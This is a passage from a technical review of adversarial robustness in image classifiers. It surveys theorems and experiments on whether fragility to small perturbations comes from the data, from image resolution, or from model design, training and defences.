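2. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in A and at least ε from A's boundary. The points that meet this condition form the core of A, so the core contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. The core has very little volume. If A is the whole ball, removing a layer of thickness ε leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of shapes, implies that no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share.

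For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the core has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of A's volume. If all classes are equally common, each must be localized in this way, though the guarantee on how many of its members the small region contains is weaker.

The requirement is easy to meet in high dimensions. A class spread evenly through a ball of radius 0.99 meets it at ε = 0.01, because that ball has only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the unit ball's volume. So the evidence that images are localized, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues collected at several resolutions in 2026, does not establish that a robust classifier exists.

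### Localized classes that stay apart

If two classes are localized in the same tiny region, no classifier can be accurate, let alone robust. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of the class's members, and at most a share γ of the class's members may lie within 2ε of another class's set. They prove that under these conditions there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ.

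The classifier labels a point "cat" if the point is within ε of the cat set and not within ε of any other set. If a cat image lies in the cat set and more than 2ε from every other set, an attack of size ε leaves it within ε of the cat set and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label. At most a fraction δ + γ of cat images lie outside the cat set or within 2ε of another set.

This proof uses only the gap between the sets, not their volume. Robust error can be low even when the gap is incomplete. In one of their examples, the inputs fill a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. One class lies in a very thin slab where the first coordinate is near zero, and the other in a similar slab where the second is near zero. The slabs cross, but only points near the crossing are at risk. With ε = 0.01, the robust error is about 2% in any number of dimensions.

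#### A peaked class on the sphere

Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the sphere depends on V, the peak density of a class relative to the uniform density. Pal and colleagues construct a class for which V is infinite. Its members lie at distances from 0 to 0.1 from a pole, all equally likely, measured along the surface of the unit sphere. A high-dimensional sphere has hardly any surface that close to a pole, so the density must rise steeply towards it. At distance t, the density is proportional to 1/sin(t)ⁿ⁻², which is infinite at the pole. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly.

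When V is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. A flat plane that cuts off the cap around the pole separates the classes perfectly. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can push 10% of the first class over the cap's edge, namely the members within 0.01 of it. Almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole, so the attacker can push hardly any of it into the cap. If the classes are equally common, the robust error is about 5%. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can push the whole first class out of the cap, and the robust error reaches 50%.

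Moving the plane makes the classifier much more robust. Suppose the plane cuts the sphere at a distance of 0.8 from the pole, about halfway to the equator. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.5, an attacker can then make the classifier mislabel no members of the first class and fewer than 1% of the second. The new plane mislabels the members of the second class that lie between 0.1 and 0.8 from the pole, but they make up less than one in a trillion of that class.

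#### Existence without a recipe

Both constructions require knowing where each class lies. Pal and colleagues note that their theorem gives no general method for finding the classifier, so it does not conflict with proofs that finding one can be computationally infeasible. They give a method for one special case, in which each class lies near a flat surface with few dimensions. Photographs of cats and dogs do not lie near a few flat surfaces, so they fall outside this case. For each input, the method selects a few related training images and takes a majority vote of their labels. With 10,000 stored MNIST digits it was about 97% accurate, and a proof guarantees that certain perturbations, including some large ones, cannot change its answer.

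### Distances between classes

The simplest way to look for a gap in real data is to measure the distance between images with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this for four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image from another class in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest distances.

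| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance, as a multiple of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a handful of images were exceptions: duplicates, some with conflicting labels, and very noisy pictures.

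Half the distance matters because an attacker can move images of both classes towards each other. If the gap holds for every possible member of each class, not just for the images in the dataset, then a classifier that labels each input by the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than half the gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on such datasets, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods. The two do conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the classes overlap.

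However, a gap between sampled images is very weak evidence of a gap between classes. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any of their 3,072 values, and at least one difference is nearly always large. Suppose someone generates 50,000 images of random static the size of CIFAR-10 images and labels each one by tossing a coin. Even the closest two would differ by about 0.9 at some value. These images would be much better separated than those in CIFAR-10, but no classifier could predict the label of a new one better than chance.

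Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the full distribution. They argue that any confusable images must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. Images of random static labeled by coin toss would pass that test too, because new images would also be far from the old ones. CIFAR-10 differs from static in having predictable labels, but distances between classes do not measure that predictability.

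A real gap between classes may also be hard to exploit. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are separated, an image can be closer to images of another class than to any sampled image of its own, so a nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels it. The size of the gap also doesn't determine how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes, and the robust accuracy of trained networks ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

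### The best possible score on a set of images

A single pair of similar images with different labels is enough to destroy a gap, even if every other image is safe. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images. They start from the fact that if an attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 into the same picture, no classifier can get both right under attack. For k images from each of two classes, the calculation works as follows:

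1. Mark every pair of one 3 and one 7 whose distance is at most twice the attack size. The attacker can make the two images in such a pair meet in the middle.
2. Find the largest number of marked pairs, m, that can be chosen without using any image twice.
3. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each chosen pair, so the robust error is at least m/(2k).

A classical theorem about matchings shows that some classifier reaches this figure exactly. The theorem implies that giving up on m well-chosen images removes every conflict, so a classifier can label all the remaining images robustly. For example, if 400 pairs can be chosen from 2,000 images of each class, the best possible robust error is 10%.

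Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks, this limit was almost always zero until the attack size reached 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. For ℓ2 attacks, they compared the limit with the error of adversarially trained networks on the same data and found a gap that widened as the attack grew. Training stopped working beyond an ℓ2 size of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Although training failed soonest on CIFAR-10, that dataset left the most room for a robust classifier, since it needed by far the largest perturbation before even the best possible classifier did no better than chance.

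#### More than two classes

With three classes, a classifier's accuracy under attack depends on whether the attacker can make three images identical or only two at a time. Take one image from each class, all equally common. If any two can be made identical but never all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible labels gets each image right half the time. If all three can be made identical, the best possible accuracy is a third.

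Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the calculation to such groups. Ten classes with 5,000 images each have about 10³⁷ possible groups, too many to check, so they considered only small ones. The resulting limit may overstate the best possible accuracy but cannot understate it. They also calculated a lower bound on that accuracy, and the two bounds nearly matched at the attack sizes researchers normally use. The gap between the best possible classifier and adversarially trained networks was much larger than with two classes.

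*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents faster algorithms that also leave out the larger groups, and tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory from the share of wrong answers to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, which penalises a network according to how little probability it gave the correct label. Most networks train on cross-entropy, so researchers can now compare a network's training loss under attack with the lowest loss any classifier could reach on the same images.

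#### Why a limit of zero says little

All these calculations give the best score on a particular set of images, and a classifier only has to be right near those images to achieve it. García Trillos and García Trillos note that the calculation does not constrain the classifier's answers farther than ε from the data, where nearly every new photograph lies.

Two Gaussian classes, for which Bhagoji and colleagues derived the exact minimum robust error, show how misleading the matching calculation can be. Suppose each class has noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, and the class centres lie at a distance of 3 on either side of the origin. The best classifier has an error of 0.13% without an attack. Its robust error is 16% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 and 50% at size 3, where the attacker can make the two classes identical. But if we draw 2,000 random points from each class,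 all pairs from different classes are likely to be at least 70 apart. The matching calculation would therefore give a minimum robust error of zero for attacks up to size 35.

On average, the calculation underestimates the limit because it optimizes the classifier for the sampled images. A limit well above zero on a large sample is therefore evidence that the task restricts robustness. The zeros that Bhagoji and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks are compatible with a strict limit on the full distribution, as they would be in the Gaussian case.

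### Testing an error region on new images

The measurements in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* are less affected by this problem because they include images that were not used to construct the region. The method looks for a region that contains a chosen share of images but that few other images would enter after a small perturbation. For ℓ∞ attacks, it finds the training images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the hypothetical error region. A classifier that was wrong only in that region would still be correct after a small perturbation to an image deep inside a box.

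To compare fairly with real networks, the method can start from a region about as large as a network's ordinary error rate. The table compares such regions with adversarially trained or otherwise robust networks published by 2019.

| Dataset and attack | Images in the region | Images in or within reach of the region | Network's error, no attack | Network's error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
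| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8 brightness steps | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

For ℓ2 attacks of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the method found a region containing 5.14% of test images that only another 0.69% could reach.

The true limits set by concentration may be even lower, because the method searches only simple shapes. Switching to half-spaces in a later search cut one CIFAR-10 estimate by about two-thirds. The small gap for MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks therefore does not prove that the network was close to the best possible robustness.

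Checking the regions on new images changed the results. One CIFAR-10 region contained or was within reach of 18.13% of test images, but only 13.69% of training images. The gap between training and test images was large for regions defined by neural networks. The researchers chose the number of boxes using the test images, which makes the estimates slightly too favourable, but adjusting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

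A different weakness of these measurements is that they ignore the labels. Shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 would leave the estimates unchanged, although no classifier could then beat guessing. The estimates count against the argument that a tiny error rate is enough to cause fragility, but they do not show that a classifier could get the remaining images right.

### What trained networks establish

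Testing a network on new, correctly labelled images avoids both weaknesses. The CIFAR-10 network in the table classified about 47% of test images correctly under attack. If the attack was nearly as strong as possible, the unavoidable robust error on this task is at most about 53% at that perturbation size. On the same assumption, the MNIST result limits the unavoidable error to about 11% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Certified defences don't require an assumption about the attack, because they prove that no perturbation within a stated size changes the answer. Pal and colleagues cite the non-trivial guarantees these defences achieve on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as a reason to question whether fragility is inevitable.

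Each more robust network lowers the upper bound on the smallest robust error any classifier could achieve on photographs, but no measurement so far has established a useful lower bound at the usual ℓ∞ attack sizes. A lower bound would require many pairs of images that have different labels and are close enough for an attack to change both into the same image. The standard datasets contain no such pairs apart from a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

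## Whether fragility grows when only image resolution changes

Changing only the resolution of the pictures tests more directly whether high dimension makes classifiers fragile. A picture of a cat at 400 by 400 pixels has 39 times as many values as the same picture at 64 by 64, but it shows the same cat. If high dimension itself causes fragility, classifiers should be easier to fool on the larger version.

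### Enlarging pictures by copying pixels

Shafahi and colleagues solved the simplest case exactly. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and adds no information. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier then grows by a factor of exactly b. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

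1. Take any classifier for large digits and use it on small ones by enlarging them first. Enlarging repeats each change b² times, so a change of length ε becomes one of length bε. If every small-digit classifier can be fooled at ε, every large-digit classifier can therefore be fooled at bε.
2. Take any classifier for small digits and use it on large ones by averaging each block. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε. If every large-digit classifier can be fooled at bε, every small-digit classifier can therefore be fooled at ε.

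The squared length of the perturbation and the number of dimensions both grow by a factor of b², so the mean squared distortion stays the same, and the increase in dimension alone does not change the task.

Resolution did change the behaviour of trained networks. Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers on images of digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger inputs. After ordinary training, the classifiers for larger images were far more fragile. Since the theorem rules out a task-level cause, they attributed this to "the weakness of the training process". After adversarial training, each doubling of the width doubled the ℓ2 perturbation that the classifiers withstood, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

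They suspected that these adversarially trained classifiers were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that effectively averages each block of pixels will show it, no matter how fragile it is on small digits.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, copying pixels to enlarge the images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. The networks had the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure at every size. After ordinary training, the slopes of the loss still grew with the square root of the dimension. The dimension grows 64-fold from 32 to 256 pixels a side, so a change about an eighth as large per value should do the same damage at the larger size. Strong enough adversarial training removed this growth, and accuracy began to fall only when the growth was nearly gone. The trade-off between accuracy and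 fragility was then the same at every size, as if the networks first shrank the images back to 32 pixels a side.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a less regular pattern for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images resized by interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also worse at very small sizes under every attack except one.

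### Adding a grey border

A plain border also adds dimensions to an image without adding information. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) put grey borders around MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and trained a convolutional network at each size. A 3-pixel border raises the number of values in an MNIST digit from 784 to 1,156.

A classifier can ignore the border, so widening it does not change the best achievable ℓ2 robustness. But the trained networks became more fragile as the border widened. On MNIST, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them shrank and then levelled off.

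Haldar and colleagues' theory suggests how this can happen. In a fully connected network, a border value that is always 0.5 has the same effect as a bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Training can therefore put weight on hundreds of border pixels without affecting the network's output on ordinary pictures, but those weights do affect the output when an attacker changes the border pixels.

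Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi had found two remedies for unused directions, smaller starting weights and a penalty on large weights. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, these improved robustness only slightly. However, the simulated data included a random shift for each cluster of points that extended into the extra dimensions. This made those dimensions useful to the network for identifying the cluster, unlike a grey border, which is the same for every class.

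They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Fragility to ℓ∞ attacks rose with resolution, but the estimated number of dimensions in which the photographs vary hardly changed. One method gave 21, 22 and 23 for the three sizes, and another gave 12 for all three.

### Photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind in 2026. They started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so each dataset showed the same content at every size:

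- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each picture.

The researchers used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image network. They trained each in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a program that removes noise from the input. With three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

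#### Localization

They first tested whether the inevitability theorems could apply to these images. For each class, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

A larger λ means the class is more localized. This calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the paper uses smaller images and at least 30,000 versions per class, made by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The table gives the average over classes, with the value for the whole dataset in brackets.

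| Dataset | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.82 (1.35) | 2.91 (2.31) |
| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.27 (1.86) |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 (1.17) | 1.66 (1.53) | 2.02 (1.87) | 2.70 (2.46) |

For VegSeed, the typical width of the box fell from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96. Part of this fall is an artefact, because with only 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For Gaussian data, the artefact would add roughly 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels, a small part of the rise of 2.1.

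These values make Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube useless. A class that fits in the box has a peak density of at least 1/volume, or exp(λn). At mean squared distortion γ, the smallest upper limit the theorem can then place on the safe share of the class is

exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ)).

This is below 1 only if γ is at least about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels, that means a distortion of 0.25, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. The distortions that fooled the networks were all below 0.001.

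The classes in a dataset share much of their localization, so comparing one class with the whole cube exaggerates how localized that class is. But even if the bound worked equally well inside the box for the whole dataset, the smallest difference in the table (0.11, for ResynthDB at 32 pixels) would still require a distortion of 0.035.

#### Distortion needed to fool the networks

For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each correctly classified image. They then recorded the mean squared distortion needed to change the labels of 90% of those images. The table gives this distortion, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution.

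| Dataset | 64 pixels a side | 128 | 256 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

For VegSeed, the typical change falls from 6.6 brightness steps per value to 1.7. For ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change is less than half a step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the altered picture might undo some of these attacks.

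### Two predictions compared with the results

If images stay at a fixed ℓ2 distance from the boundary, the mean squared distortion should be inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so it should fall 39-fold as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side. If photographs behave like enlarged digits under the best possible classifier, it shouldn't fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't compare these predictions, so the figures below are calculated from their published values.

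| | Fall in mean squared distortion | Growth in ℓ2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction: fixed ℓ2 distance | 39-fold | none |
| Prediction: enlarged-digit theorem | none | 6.25-fold |
| VegSeed | 15-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Food-30 | 5.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 23-fold | 1.3-fold |

All three results lie between the predictions. Whether fragility grew depends on the measure, because the attacker needed a smaller change per value but a perturbation of greater overall length.

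Even an exact 39-fold fall would not show whether the cause lies in the task or the method. The task could be the cause because the inevitability theorem for the cube predicts a fixed ℓ2 distance if the peak density of a class stays bounded. But we would also expect a fixed ℓ2 distance from a network's usual starting weights, which are part of the method.

The second step of Shafahi and colleagues' proof is more helpful because it also works for photographs. A classifier for 64-by-64-pixel pictures can label a 256-by-256 picture by first averaging each 4-by-4 block. Averaging never increases the mean squared distortion of a perturbation, so by this measure the combined classifier is at least as robust on the large pictures as the original is on the small ones. Therefore, as long as the small pictures are block averages of the large ones, the best achievable robust accuracy at a given mean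 squared distortion cannot fall as resolution rises.

For VegSeed, the best network at 256 pixels failed at about a ninth of the distortion that the best network at 64 pixels withstood. Shrinking the large images by averaging pixels, then using a network trained on such averages, should recover most of that difference. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their images by interpolation, which is similar but not identical to averaging. The task itself may still limit robustness at every resolution, but that limit cannot explain why these networks did worse as the images grew.

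Shrinking images removes detail that helps identify some of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered images was typically lower at low resolution, and the 90% figure covers only images that a network classifies correctly without an attack. The high-resolution networks could therefore still have higher robust accuracy at very small distortions.

### What else changed with the resolution

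The most important difference between larger photographs and enlarged digits is that the photographs contain fine textures their smaller versions lack. These textures may include the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. If so, the number of dimensions would matter only indirectly. ResynthDB fits this explanation, since a generator may leave faint traces that shrinking destroys. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification depends on weak cues.

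The most robust network also changed with resolution. For ResynthDB it was MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. The results are very different when the architecture is fixed. The table shows how much distortion fell from 64 to 400 pixels for each adversarially trained network, again calculated from the published values.

| Architecture | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
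| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | about 5-fold | 14-fold | 342-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold | 235-fold |
| EfficientNet | 30-fold | 13-fold | 23-fold |
| CLIP | 5.7-fold | 4.9-fold | 26-fold |

The 15-fold fall for VegSeed comes partly from one unusually robust EfficientNet at 64 pixels. With ResNet-50 at every resolution, the fall is less than 6-fold. For ResynthDB, the fall was far more than 39-fold in two architectures, so their ℓ2 distances shrank too. A property of the task alone would not produce such different trends on the same pictures. Chance may explain some of the differences, because the study's 192 networks include only one for each combination of settings.

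CLIP's results are also harder to interpret because its image network accepts only 224-by-224 pictures. Every picture was resized first, so the network's input dimension never changed. At 64 pixels, the attacker controlled 12,288 values, from which the resizing step produced all 150,528 network inputs, so the attacker could make only smooth changes to what the network received. At 400 pixels, the attacker had much more freedom.

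VegSeed had only 240 training photographs per class at every image size, so the amount of training data did not grow with the dimension. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension, so 39 times as many dimensions would require about six times as many photographs. A shortage of data could therefore have caused some of the fall.

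Adversarial training may not have been equally strong at every image size either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed 200 attack steps of size 0.01 during training. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for such attacks, no training perturbation was longer than 2. A perturbation of that length has a mean squared distortion of 0.0003 in an image 64 pixels wide, but only 0.000008 in one 400 pixels wide. Training of this kind would itself push the results towards a fixed ℓ2 distance.

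Finally, if the attacks overestimated the smallest successful perturbation more for small images than for large ones, the measured fall is steeper than the true one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a different pattern using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes. Their adversarially trained networks achieved a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at the full 256 pixels than on shrunken versions. The two findings are compatible because this one takes accuracy into account. Extra detail can make a network more accurate, and adversarial training can then trade some of that accuracy for robustness.

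### Attacks that aim for a particular label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which have to produce a chosen wrong label. They proved that the extra distortion this requires becomes negligible as dimension grows, provided that every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. Reaching a small region instead of one that fills half the cube takes an additional ℓ2 step whose length does not depend on dimension. With ten equal regions, that length is about 0.9. At a fixed mean squared distortion, the rest of the perturbation grows with the square root of the dimension, so the additional step becomes a smaller share of the total. But the theorem also requires a bounded peak density, and the localization measurements suggest that real images do not meet this condition.

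In the experiments, targeted attacks needed more distortion than untargeted ones at every resolution. Averaged over target labels, the ratio of targeted to untargeted distortion fell from 3.8 at 64 pixels to 2.3 at 400 for VegSeed, and from 3.6 to 2.6 for Food-30. For ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9, with lower values in between.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing studies each vary one or two of the relevant factors. A single experiment could vary them separately by starting with a large collection of 256-pixel photographs and training the same architecture on five versions:

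| Version | Values per picture | Fine detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small: average of each 4-by-4 block | 12,288 | no |
| Copied: small version enlarged by copying pixels | 196,608 | no |
| Bordered: small version inside a grey border | 196,608 | no |
| Full: original photograph | 196,608 | yes |
| Averaged: original photograph, with a fixed first layer that averages each block | 196,608 | removed by the network |

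Adversarial training and attacks would need the same mean squared distortion for every version except the bordered one. For the bordered version, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation should match the small version's, because a border lowers the average change per value even if the network ignores it. Several training runs per version would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

If networks do worse on the copied or bordered pictures than on the small ones, the extra dimensions cause the loss through the way networks learn, because the best achievable robustness is the same for all three. If they do worse on the full photographs than on the copied pictures, fine detail causes the loss, since the two have the same number of values. The averaged version is a check on the argument that robustness need not fall with resolution, and it should match the small version in both accuracy and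 robustness.

Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the photographs would test whether a lack of data produces the fragility. If it does, the gap between the full and small versions should be much wider with fewer photographs. If the gap stays the same, the training objective or the architecture is a more likely cause.

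## Whether changing the model, the training or the defence removes fragility

To test whether fragility comes from the implementation, researchers replace the suspected part and attack the new system. They have tried this with layers, training labels, whole families of models and dozens of proposed defences. Some of the changes that seemed to work had only made the attack fail, and the model was still fragile.

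### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences worked only because they left attacks without a usable slope. Some defences inserted a step with sudden jumps, some added randomness, and some ran the input through a calculation so long that the slope vanished or blew up. An attacker can get around all three kinds, for instance by using a smooth approximation of the jumping step, averaging the slope over many random draws, or preparing the attack on an undefended network and then using it on the defended one.

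Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, which lie 0.067 apart. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its level unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack never starts. Now let the attacker raise each value by up to 8 brightness steps, or 0.031. If the values are spread evenly between levels, 47% of them are close enough to a rounding threshold to jump a whole level. The average change after rounding is 47% of 0.067, which is 0.031 again. Against a linear classifier, the attack is on average as strong as it was without the defence. (Thresholding did help Schmidt and colleagues on MNIST, but only because nearly all pixels in those digits are far from the threshold.)

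The RobustBench leaderboard tests published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which need no access to the network's internals. In a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, an ordinary Wide ResNet classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 0.00% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 brightness steps. Four of the listed defences scored below 2% under attack, and two of those had appeared at leading conferences.

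RobustBench doesn't accept defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation while classifying. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that attacks designed for such defences often break them. Their example is a 2025 method that classifies images using the internal features of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The method's robustness relied heavily on random noise and dropped substantially when the attack averaged over that noise.

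### Layers, units and optimisers

Batch normalization is a common layer that makes deep networks easier to train. It takes each unit's value, subtracts the unit's mean over the current small batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without it. The attack sizes below are approximate conversions from the paper's rescaled pixel values.

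| Dataset and network | Largest change, in brightness steps | Clean accuracy without → with the layer | Accuracy under attack without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | 4 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27% → 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | 2 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 53% → 36% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 20% → 15% |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG (right label among top five) | 0.6 | 90.4% → 91.5% | 33% → 22% |

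VGG is an older, simpler design than the Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet "without" the layer still had one copy of it, just before the output.

Batch normalization clearly makes a difference, but it can't be the main cause of fragility. Without it, nearly half the CIFAR-10 images still fooled the VGG network when their pixels were changed by only 2 brightness steps. Depth mattered as much. In a longer training run, going from 8 to 13 layers without batch normalization lowered accuracy under attack by 15 percentage points, the same drop as adding batch normalization to the 8-layer network. Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples in 2013, two years before batch normalization appeared.

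Galloway and colleagues also tested whether hidden gradients might explain their ImageNet results, by transferring attacks between networks. Under attacks made on an 11-layer network with batch normalization, a 13-layer network had 58.2% accuracy without batch normalization and 45.0% with it. When the source network had no batch normalization, the order reversed, and the 13-layer network had 37.8% accuracy without it and 42.9% with it. Attacks transferred best when both networks had batch normalization or both lacked it. Averaged over both sources, removing it raised accuracy by about 4 points at 13 layers and not at all at 19, so this test supports the main result only weakly.

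*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes a replacement for batch normalization. It also describes networks that reached record accuracy by batch-normalizing clean and adversarial images separately during training, which suggests that the two kinds of image have different batch statistics.

Changing a network's units has had mixed results. Goodfellow and colleagues' strongly curved units resisted attacks but couldn't fit the training images. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. On the 2020 leaderboard, its accuracy was 79.28% on clean inputs and 18.50% under attack. The latter is well above zero, but adversarial training had already reached 44.04% with a conventional network in 2018. The two entries differ in more than their units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the units' effect.

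Changes to the optimiser have also had limited effects. A tenfold higher learning rate did not make Galloway and colleagues' batch-normalized networks more robust. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the errors specific to one network but did not change the average perturbation needed to manipulate shared features.

### Mislabelled training images

Standard image collections contain some wrong labels, and large networks usually learn them anyway. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that fitting wrong labels can make a classifier of any design fragile. Suppose the data lie in 100 equally likely small balls, each containing a single class, and 1% of training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. In that case,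 a classifier that fits every training label has an error within 2ρ of every input, because any two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart.

Photographs are too far apart for this argument to apply. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image with a different label was 0.220, seven times the usual attack size. An attack of that usual size therefore can't turn a test image labelled "cat" into a training image of a cat mislabelled "dog". The theorem does not rule out a classifier that memorises every wrong label in CIFAR-10 and is still robust on every test image. If label noise makes real networks fragile, the cause must be the way they fit the wrong labels.

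Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie near whole numbers on a line, and the true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number add up to an odd number. A learner restricted to such rules can't fit the flipped training labels, so it finds the true rule and withstands any change to the input smaller than a quarter. A learner that builds its answer from intervals can put a tiny interval around each flipped example. It can remain perfectly accurate on new inputs, but with enough training data, at least 10% of them have an adversarial example within any fixed distance, however small.

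They saw a similar effect in networks trained on noisy copies of two MNIST digits, a 0 and a 1, with some labels flipped. When the copies varied little, the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels and stayed robust. It did memorise them when the copies varied a lot, and over a range of noise levels its error under attack rose sharply while its ordinary test error stayed near zero. Most adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. Stopping training early prevented much of the loss of robustness.

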